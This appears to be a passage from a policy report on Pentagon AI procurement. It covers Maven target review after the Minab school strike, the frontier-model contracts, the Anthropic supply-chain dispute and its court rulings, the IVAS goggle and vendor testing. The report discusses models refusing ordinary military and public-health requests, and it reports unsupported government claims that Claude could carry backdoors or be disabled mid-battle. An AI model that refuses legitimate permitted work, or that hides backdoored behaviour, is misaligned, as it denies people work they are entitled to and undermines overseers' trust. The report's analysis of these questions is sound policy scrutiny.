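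Within a week, two stages of a standard damage review had indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. His sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for "expediency". The warnings were alerts in the target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a letter released by his office (2026), Sen. Tim Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off.

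No published investigation has determined whether AI was to blame for the strike. In March, US officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models were at fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment on AI's role because of the investigation. An officer from outside the command submitted a first version of the findings in April. One US official told Cohen that the findings had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed more study. They were still unpublished on November 26.

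Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who maintain the target lists. The base was a fixed target that planners would have selected in advance, while the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. On this account, AI might even have prevented the strike, because computer vision can compare old and new satellite images, and that comparison would have shown the new walls. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

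O'Connor, by contrast, writes that media reports citing US officials listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. The accounts are compatible if an old error put the school on the list and the pace of the first day left reviewers too little time to catch it. The investigators could check this by finding out which records the reviewers saw, how long they spent reviewing the site, and whether Claude had summarized any documents about it.

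### Why a human reviewer may not catch the errors

The US military says that commanders always make the final decision. That protects civilians only if the people checking the targets have the time, information and authority to reject them.

One targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Suppose that one proposed target in ten is wrong, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in two minutes but only 50% in 45 seconds:

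| | Two minutes each | 45 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets reviewed in an hour | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong targets among them | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong targets approved, on average | 0.6 | 4 |

The reviewer handles less than three times as many targets but approves almost seven times as many wrong ones. The catch rates are invented. Real ones could be better, because software that gathers the evidence in one place also saves the reviewer time. The Pentagon could measure them by mixing known false targets into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject.

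More time does not help a reviewer who relies on the same faulty information as the system. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would have looked over the Minab target in the day or two before the strike. Unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones, they had little reason to doubt that it was a military site. A language model could create a similar problem if it summarized twenty documents and left out the one that mentioned a school. The summary would read just as smoothly, so the reviewer would not notice the omission.

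Reviewers also learn to trust a system that is usually right. Manson described an artillery targeter who began as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. If 98 of every 100 proposals are good, a reviewer who accepts them all may never hear about the two bad ones. The software's confidence can be a poor guide. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its stated confidence was 90%, Air Force Times reported.

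According to Cohen's sources, the warnings worked at Minab, but commanders bypassed them. A better label on the screen would not have stopped them. The software could instead withhold coordinates until someone outside the strike team has checked a recent image, though this would mean losing some moving targets. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

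Lewis thinks checking a strike's results matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. But Cohen reported that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the standard damage review for Minab. One US official said the independent investigation replaced that stage, while Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead. According to ProPublica, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. With so few people examining mistaken strikes, neither Palantir nor the Pentagon can learn how often the targets are wrong, and officials who call the system accurate may sincerely believe it.

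## Frontier AI companies and the Pentagon: contracts, reliability and refusals

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. US forces used Anthropic's language model, Claude, in Maven during the war with Iran. Eight months after the agreements, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic said it had set one of the limits because Claude was not reliable enough for the use it ruled out, whereas contractors more often get into trouble for promising too much.

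### What the four agreements covered

The terms were mostly secret until the news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), each agreement was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon did not promise to spend that much. The companies would give the Pentagon access to their best models and build prototypes for uses such as logistics, intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "warfighting".

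They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, brief officials on how their models performed, and run training seminars and crisis simulations. A seller that advises on strategy can steer it toward its own products, which was the same objection raised to letting lead systems integrators write requirements. The Pentagon reduced this risk by hiring four competitors, but all four gain if the Pentagon buys more frontier AI.

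Another item was "risk forecasting", in which the companies would predict the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said that such forecasts had so far contained little evidence and focused on speculative risks that suited the companies. Developers see new abilities and faults before anyone else, so their forecasts can help the Pentagon decide what to test, but they are a poor substitute for testing.

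The stated aim of the prototypes was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which almost any working tool would do. The Intercept reports no accuracy target or pass mark in the documents, though there may be one in the many passages the government blacked out. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award as an other transaction agreement, in which a large production order depends on a successful prototype. If no target was set in advance, officials can decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

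More is known about testing because of Anthropic's later lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a new version of Claude is tested before the military uses it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the evaluation. This is much better than the arrangement on SBInet, where Boeing ran its own tests. But the results are not public, and a model that answers test prompts well may still do badly inside a larger system.

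The agreements also allowed the Pentagon to give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses. Developers need such data to improve a model, but the Pentagon must then keep a second set private for its own tests.

The Pentagon later added deliverables, whose descriptions the government has also blacked out. A February 27, 2026, amendment to OpenAI's agreement places company engineers with military units, including combatant commands. Engineers who work beside users can fix faults quickly, as Anduril's did in Ukraine. They may also be the first to learn of a failure, so the units need to keep their own records.

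### GenAI.mil and the 30-day rule

Most Pentagon staff encounter these models through GenAI.mil, a website that the department opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The site was meant for about three million military and civilian employees, and the Pentagon said in February 2026 that more than a million people had used it. The department also announced that it would add models from OpenAI and xAI. The number of users shows demand for the service but doesn't measure how often its answers are right. Wrong answers are a minor problem for someone drafting a memo, who can correct them, but a bigger one for someone who can't check the answer.

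On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered new models into use within 30 days of their public release. He made that speed a main criterion for choosing future models. There is a good argument for the order. If companies release a better model every three months and the military takes six months to approve each one, its staff will always be two releases behind and will keep making mistakes that the newest model would avoid. With a 30-day limit, they would be one release behind for one month in three and up to date the rest of the time.

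Thirty days is also less rushed for testing a language model than for testing a drone. The 299 straight successes needed to show 99% reliability could take months of flying for a drone but perhaps an hour of computing for a model. The slow part is writing realistic questions, agreeing on the right answers and finding soldiers to try the whole system. An office can test a new model in a few days if it has done this work in advance, but it will probably have to skip some of the work if it starts on the day of the release.

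### Able models in particular systems

Frontier models have improved faster than most forecasters expected, and nobody in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon questioned their general ability. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and models released since then are considerably stronger. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defending computer networks. According to news reports the court cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk.

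A stronger model doesn't improve the rest of the system, however. Suppose a model summarizes intelligence files for a targeting team and makes a serious mistake in 4% of them, and suppose 5% of the files are out of date. If the model can't tell which files are old, about 8.8% of the summaries will mislead the team. Halving the model's mistakes would reduce this only to 6.9%, and eliminating them would reduce it to 5%. A very capable model might notice that a file was old, which would make the gain larger.

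### What "minimal refusal rates" could mean

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the versions they sell to the public also refuse ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon therefore has a legitimate reason to ask for fewer refusals.

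The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a released document, an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement, that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", which are models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". Another document shows that OpenAI and the government signed a version of the agreement with the same number on February 6, 2026.

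OpenAI says that the released document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon took it out. The government's lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew this and said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents are the government's own. Both parties' firm denials make it more likely than not that the phrase was dropped. The final text would settle the matter, but the government blacked out the whole passage in the version signed on February 27. Either way, OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the phrase.

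Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It could also mean, more narrowly, that the model stops refusing legitimate military tasks but still refuses others. The document does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

On either reading, the refusal rate is a poor target by itself. Suppose a unit sends a model 1,000 requests, and in 100 of them the evidence is too thin for a reliable answer. One model declines 80 of those and mistakenly declines 20 good requests, so its refusal rate is 10% and it gives 20 unreliable answers. Another model declines nothing, so its refusal rate is zero, but it gives 100 unreliable answers. The first model's refusals annoy its users, but they can see each one and look elsewhere, whereas they may not notice the second model's bad answers.

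Engineers may be able to make a model decline fewer tasks for safety reasons without changing how often it admits that the evidence is weak. The Pentagon would need to measure both to know whether they had succeeded. It could set separate limits for refusals of legitimate tasks and for errors in the answers the model gives, and keep a list of requests the model should always decline, such as planning a strike on a working hospital.

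### Anthropic's two limits

In Anthropic's case, the refusals came from the company, not its model. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or technically enforce the limits.

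In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Undersecretary Emil Michael in emails that Claude's training and testing had not shown it to be safe for either use. He wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess the military. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

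On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

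OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks that same day, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI announced limits similar to Anthropic's, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that it could enforce them better because its models would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. It also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and to settle with Anthropic.

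Some outsiders doubt that OpenAI's limits bind the Pentagon. The Intercept concluded that the deal allows anything the government considers legal. Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic helps to fund, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the published language. The February 27 amendment includes a section called "System Oversight", but the government has blacked out all of it.

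### How good was Anthropic's evidence?

Anthropic's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons needs evidence, as the opposite claim would. The court's account of the emails includes the company's reasoning but no error rates. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude, but it did not dispute the statement with results of its own.

The statement is still more credible than most sellers' claims, because it cost the company money. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company also had something to gain, since a reputation for caution appeals to some customers and employees. So its willingness to lose money shows that it was serious, but not that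 its technical judgment was right.

The two limits also differ in that testers can measure whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon, but no test can settle whether the government should use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. Reliability may change with the next model, so Amodei's judgment from early 2026 is weak evidence about models released since. On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The company defended both limits together and called them part of its founding purpose, which made it easier for the Pentagon to treat its technical warning about weapons as a political position.

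### The Pentagon's case against a vendor's veto

The Pentagon's central argument is that elected leaders and the law, not a software supplier, should decide how the military fights. A commander cannot plan around a tool if its maker may object halfway through an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits, which would be absurd during an incoming missile attack.

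Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic told the Pentagon before the designation that it had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

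The worry also extends to future contracts. In May, a government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

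This is a strong argument about who should decide, but it doesn't help the Pentagon judge whether the product works, because using an unreliable system can be lawful. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load without claiming authority over the mission, and a pilot who exceeds it in an emergency does so knowingly. The Pentagon could have treated Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons the same way, by recording the warning, keeping the decision for itself and testing the model before anyone relied on it. Anthropic could have offered the limit as a warning instead of a prohibition.

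### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers manipulation by any person.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling or event |
| --- | --- | --- |
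| March 26 | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Declines to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Sets aside the designation under the older law |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

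The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in March that the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company. In August, Judge Rita Lin of that court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Claude could contain backdoors, or that Anthropic could disable it during a battle. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Michael had also emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

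In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The company's good intentions did not matter, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

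Both courts can be right about the technology. A delivered model does not change, but its replacement may behave differently, and the 30-day rule would make replacements more frequent. However, the Pentagon tests each replacement before using it, and Lin pointed out that the government's record contained no explanation of why this was not enough. By sending the model the relevant requests, testers would quite easily find a restriction that the company had announced, but a hidden one would be much harder to find in any company's model. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions also fit the models that replaced Claude.

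The case was still open in November 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has turned to other suppliers. In May it signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, DW reported. Oracle became the eighth, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The announcement described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". In September, Vincent (2026) wrote in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was also starting to deploy frontier models tuned for military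 work. That tuning is one more reason to test the new models in the systems where Claude used to run.

### What other sellers may conclude

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that the 2018 law should not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

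The bid example shows how this could affect what sellers say. In that example, an accurate bid was worth $6 million, and overstating was more profitable as long as the expected penalty was below $8 million. Now suppose that stating a limit also carries a 5% chance of an exclusion that would cost the company $50 million in other business. The accurate bid is then worth only $3.5 million. An overstated bid wins half the time and can be penalized only if it wins, so it is still worth 0.50 × (20 − pF) million dollars, where pF is the expected penalty for a winning bid. That is more than $3.5 million until pF reaches $13 million. If the government catches one overstating winner in ten, the fine needed to deter overstatement rises from $80 million to $130 million.

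The real effect may be smaller. Anthropic lost its place because it insisted on a restriction, and a company that described its model's weaknesses but accepted "all lawful uses" might have had no trouble. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but government lawyers narrowed the older designation considerably in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for other work, and even to write software for national security systems.

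But a company's lawyers may not rely on such fine distinctions when deciding what to email the Pentagon. They will have noticed that a dispute over two contract terms ended with the president calling one company's staff "nut jobs". The safest course for a seller is to say nothing about weaknesses the buyer hasn't asked about. The Pentagon can counter this by asking every vendor to list its known failures in writing and promising not to treat the answers as a refusal to serve. The Intercept is still waiting for the government to release its classified-network agreements with the companies other than OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has asked.

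## Checks before the contract is signed: requirements, evidence and terms

A buyer has the most power over a seller before signing a contract, while the seller still wants the money and no military unit depends on the product. Officials can use that power to write a requirement the product could fail and to ask for the seller's evidence. They can also test the product on examples the seller has never seen and put the right to keep testing into the contract, but they often skip some of these steps.

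### A headset without a pass mark

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a military goggle with thermal and low-light sensors that laid digital information over a soldier's view. Microsoft began developing it in 2018, and in 2021 the Army gave the company an other transaction agreement worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years.

The Army sensibly developed its Integrated Visual Augmentation System goggle by repeatedly testing prototypes with soldiers, surveying them and changing the design. It aimed to tie the program's success to whether soldiers accepted the goggle. But the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the program office had never defined how much acceptance was enough, and that Army policy did not require it to. The auditors reviewed answers to 56 survey questions from a two-week test in April 2021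 and found both positive and negative views. Without a minimum acceptance level, officials could cite such results as a reason either to continue or to stop. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a goggle soldiers might not want to use.

The Army called that figure misleading because it was a ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. It also argued that acceptance is subjective, since soldiers had at first resisted night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses, and their answers depend on fatigue, weather and habit. The Army rejected the proposal for an Army-wide policy on pass marks, saying it would make programs less adaptable. The auditors replied that each program could set its own pass mark.

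Officials can measure performance as well as gather opinions, which the Army was right to consider a shaky basis for a decision. In 2022 the Pentagon's testing office found that soldiers hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, with the first version of the IVAS goggle than with their existing equipment, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*. Some soldiers also reported headaches, neck strain and motion sickness. The first version would have failed a simple requirement that soldiers shoot at least as well with the goggle as without it.

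The Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions before deciding that their reliability was "not acceptable", as it told Task & Purpose. Most of them will go into storage. GAO estimated in June 2026 that the program had cost $1.8 billion.

According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the Army tried a third version of the goggle with two infantry squads in August 2024, partly to see whether the sensors met its requirements. Two squads are about 18 soldiers, which is too few to measure acceptance well. If 13 of 18 liked a goggle, the share among all soldiers could be from about 47% to 90%. The Army says the third version was much better but too expensive to produce in large numbers, so the requirements should also have included a maximum price.

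In April 2025 the Army let Microsoft transfer the contract to Anduril and canceled an operational assessment planned for that month. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* confirms that the Army will not field any version. A pass mark protects a buyer from its own optimism as well as the seller's. The auditors did not accuse Microsoft of misleading the Army, and Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, told a House hearing in June 2026 that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led the program to adopt immature technologies.

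The Army is now developing a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril won $159 million and Rivet $195 million for prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). In August 2026, Anduril executive Quay Barnett said that Army Rangers had tried the company's first prototypes, and he volunteered that the prototypes' night-vision design was not the right one. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) also reports that he said the company had "already delivered" them. Anduril later clarified that it still owned the prototypes and had not formally delivered them.

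Barnett also sees promise in frontier models that soldiers would wear, which go beyond the program's original scope. Without a new requirement, the Army would have no standard for judging such a model. Testing of the next prototypes is expected to start in early 2027, and the Army should put its pass marks in writing before then.

### Asking the vendor for evidence

Officials can also ask the vendor to document how it built and tested its product. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, tried this with 11 vendors in 2022. It gave them worksheets for planning, developing and deploying their AI, with questions about possible harms, performance measures and plans for handling errors.

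The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that, in a number of cases, vendors' first answers were so short that officials could not tell whether the project followed the guidelines. Toh and Ayoub are harsher, writing that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. But the unit was describing first drafts, and it concluded that managers should tell vendors how much detail they want and show them examples.

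One vendor did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias, because the answer might reveal trade secrets. The unit resolved the vendor's concerns by promising to keep the answer confidential and explaining that it wanted the vendor's measurements, not its source code. The unit estimated that each worksheet takes about 2 to 6 hours, or 6 to 18 hours for all three stages, though a risky project could take much longer.

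Worksheets are most useful against selective reporting, because an official can ask how many trials failed. They do little against false answers, or honest answers based on poor testing. Someone has to check the answers, but the unit found that the Pentagon relied on vendors to monitor themselves and often lacked the people or tools to monitor a product after deployment. Military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring, and as far as the unit knew, nobody in the department had yet audited a deployed AI system.

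The unit also noticed that companies with a good grasp of its guidelines tended to do better work overall. Eleven vendors are too few to prove much, but officials could easily ask about testing and risk when they compare proposals. It is unclear whether the unit still uses the guidelines, which it removed from its website in 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub.

### Testing on cases the vendor has not seen

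Testing a model on cases the vendor hasn't seen can catch an inflated figure, whatever the reason for it. Suppose a vendor reports that its model identifies vehicles correctly in 95% of images. The program office collects 400 images from the region where the unit will operate, has analysts agree on the right answers, and withholds the images from the vendor. When officials run the model, it gets 336 images right, or 84%.

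With 400 images, the model's true accuracy in that region is probably between about 80% and 88%, so bad luck cannot explain the gap. If the office had tested only 25 images and the model had got 21 right, the score would still be 84%, but the range would be about 64% to 95%, and the vendor could plausibly stand by its claim.

The gap does not prove that the vendor lied. Perhaps 300 of the images show clear weather and the model got 279 of them right (93%), while the other 100 show snow and it got 57 right (57%). The vendor may have honestly measured 95% on clear images. A unit going to a snowy region needs the snow figure, which the vendor may not have known.

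Officials have to protect the test cases. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor may be able to see them, so it is safer to run the test on government computers. Officials should also limit the number of attempts. If a vendor submits 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, luck alone could add as much as three points. The remedy is a final test on fresh cases.

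The White House budget office's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies across much of the government to use data they have defined themselves when they independently evaluate an AI system. The test data should resemble the data the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to finish the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must watch closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

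But the memo does not apply to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. It therefore covers a benefits tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) but not Maven, where a mistake could kill someone. The Pentagon's test manual also requires independent data, but most developmental and operational testing happens after the Pentagon has chosen a seller.

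### Thirteen purchases and a shortage of experts

Somebody has to write the requirements, read the worksheets and build the tests. For its April 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO studied 13 cases in depth, four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the VA and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. The auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies described difficulties in the same six areas:

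| Area | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Access to experts | VA staff struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor for benefits software |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a model's damage assessments with state partners |
| Slow contracting | VA leaders said a standard contract can take two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | The VA's standard security wording for AI was out of date |
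| Testing | Officials at the federal standards agency said no universal AI tests exist |
| Price | Vendors proposed charging about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting AI on the Army's XM30 |

A buyer that understands what it is buying can refuse bad terms, as the Army did when it rejected a price for the XM30 that would have come to more than $500 million a year.

FEMA used an existing contract for a generative AI tool that helped local communities plan for disasters, because its officials could not meet their deadlines by awarding a new one. This limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026, though GAO did not link this to the missing tests.

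FEMA staff working on the damage assessments noticed that the model struggled to tell different types of homes apart, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, and other staff who used the contract might not have known about the problem.

The auditors chose their 13 cases for variety, taking the four Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They cautioned that the results do not represent all federal AI purchases, so the review shows how these checks fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

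None of the four agencies required officials to record what they had learned from buying AI. In 2022 the Pentagon ordered a toolkit with standard contract clauses and criteria for evaluating AI, but it was still unfinished in September 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to collect lessons and share them with other agencies. Sharing would also ease the shortage of experts, because a few specialists could write a clause or test that many offices use. GSA already runs leading models through one set of performance tests and repeats them over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their higher prices.

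### Terms for a frontier model

A contract for a frontier model has to cover more than a contract for a radar, because the vendor may replace the model every few months and often runs it on computers the buyer does not control. After signing, officials may have no right to ask for anything the contract leaves out, as FEMA learned.

The contract should name independent testers, give them the same version of the model that the units will use, inside the same system, and let them share the results across the government. OMB forbids contracts that would stop an agency from disclosing test results internally. The Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, described in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, prompts buyers to consider access for auditing models and to budget for monitoring. But a program office in a hurry could easily skip these prompts.

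The vendor should also give notice before it changes the model. Suppose a new version in the vehicle example corrects 30 of the old version's errors but gets 14 images wrong that the old version got right. The vendor can truthfully say that the score rose from 84% to 88%, but if all 14 new errors are ambulances labeled as military trucks, the old version would be safer for targeting. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor go back to the previous version if it doesn't.

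The government also needs to own the logs, which should record each request, the answer and the version of the model that gave it. Logs help investigators and let officials try the same requests on a rival's model, which is also why rights to the data matter. OMB requires contracts to bar vendors from training their commercial models on an agency's private data without the agency's consent. In a military contract, that term would also help keep the withheld test cases secret.

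The contract should require the vendor to report incidents, including failures at other customers that could affect the military. It should define an incident and set a reporting deadline, or the vendor will decide what to report and when. It should also protect vendors that report promptly. The Defense Innovation Unit recommended that companies be able to disclose such problems without legal or contractual penalties. That protection has become harder to promise since the dispute with Anthropic. When several companies' products work together, the contracts should specify who investigates incidents, because each company can otherwise blame the others.

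Finally, the Pentagon can tie payment to measured results, which does not require proving that anyone lied. In the earlier bid example, overstating raised the average value of a bid from $6 million to $10 million. Suppose half of the $20 million profit depends on a withheld test of the accuracy the company promised, and an overstated product fails that test 80% of the time. A company that wins by overstating then loses $8 million of that profit on average, so its bid is worth 0.50 × (20 − 8), or $6 million, the same as the accurate bid.

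The pass mark has to allow for luck. On a 400-case test, a model that is right 95% of the time would score below 95% on almost half of its attempts, but almost never below 92%. The measure also has to reflect what the unit needs. OMB warns agencies to check that their incentives are tied to mission outcomes, since a vendor that earns more for speed will work on speed.

### Whether such terms slow buying or deter vendors

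The main objection to these terms is that they take time and may drive away the companies the military most wants. VA leaders told GAO that contracts take so long that agencies are no longer buying innovation. FEMA chose the contract with weaker terms because it had deadlines to meet. Commercial companies can earn more elsewhere, and a start-up may not have a lawyer to review 20 pages of testing clauses.

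A small company with one product needs simpler terms than Google does, and a cheap tool for drafting memos needs less scrutiny than one that ranks targets. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted a quick risk assessment to sort projects before anyone filled in a worksheet. It also advised managers to write the extra work into the contract from the start so that vendors could plan and charge for it.

But the checks take little time once officials have prepared them. The worksheets took hours, and the unit satisfied the vendor worried about trade secrets by promising confidentiality and asking a clearer question. Officials can reuse standard clauses and test cases, so the unfinished toolkit matters. The budget office's memo told civilian agencies to keep their test data from vendors, even though it was part of an effort to speed up AI adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia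 of the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

IVAS also shows that an agency saves little time by buying a product before it knows whether it works. The Army used a fast-track process for prototypes and still had no usable headset after eight years. Leading commercial companies move quickly because they drop failing ideas early. GAO found that they reassess a product's business case at least every six months and hold back their largest investments until they have validated a basic version.

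In an emergency, a commander may still need an untested tool immediately. The responsible official can then waive a check for a fixed period and record in writing which check it was and why. Doing this takes about an hour, and soldiers would know that nobody had tested the tool they were using.

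## Checks before and after fielding: testing, authorization, monitoring and penalties

A contract can give the Pentagon the right to test a model, but officials still have to run the tests before the model reaches a unit and each time the vendor changes it. Federal law requires some of these checks, but others are only department policy, so the board that Hegseth set up in January 2026 can waive them.

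### How an integrated model can fail

A language model often writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. An officer who asks which bridge can carry a tank might get a clear, well-organized answer about a bridge that engineers demolished last year, and the wording would give the officer no reason to check it.

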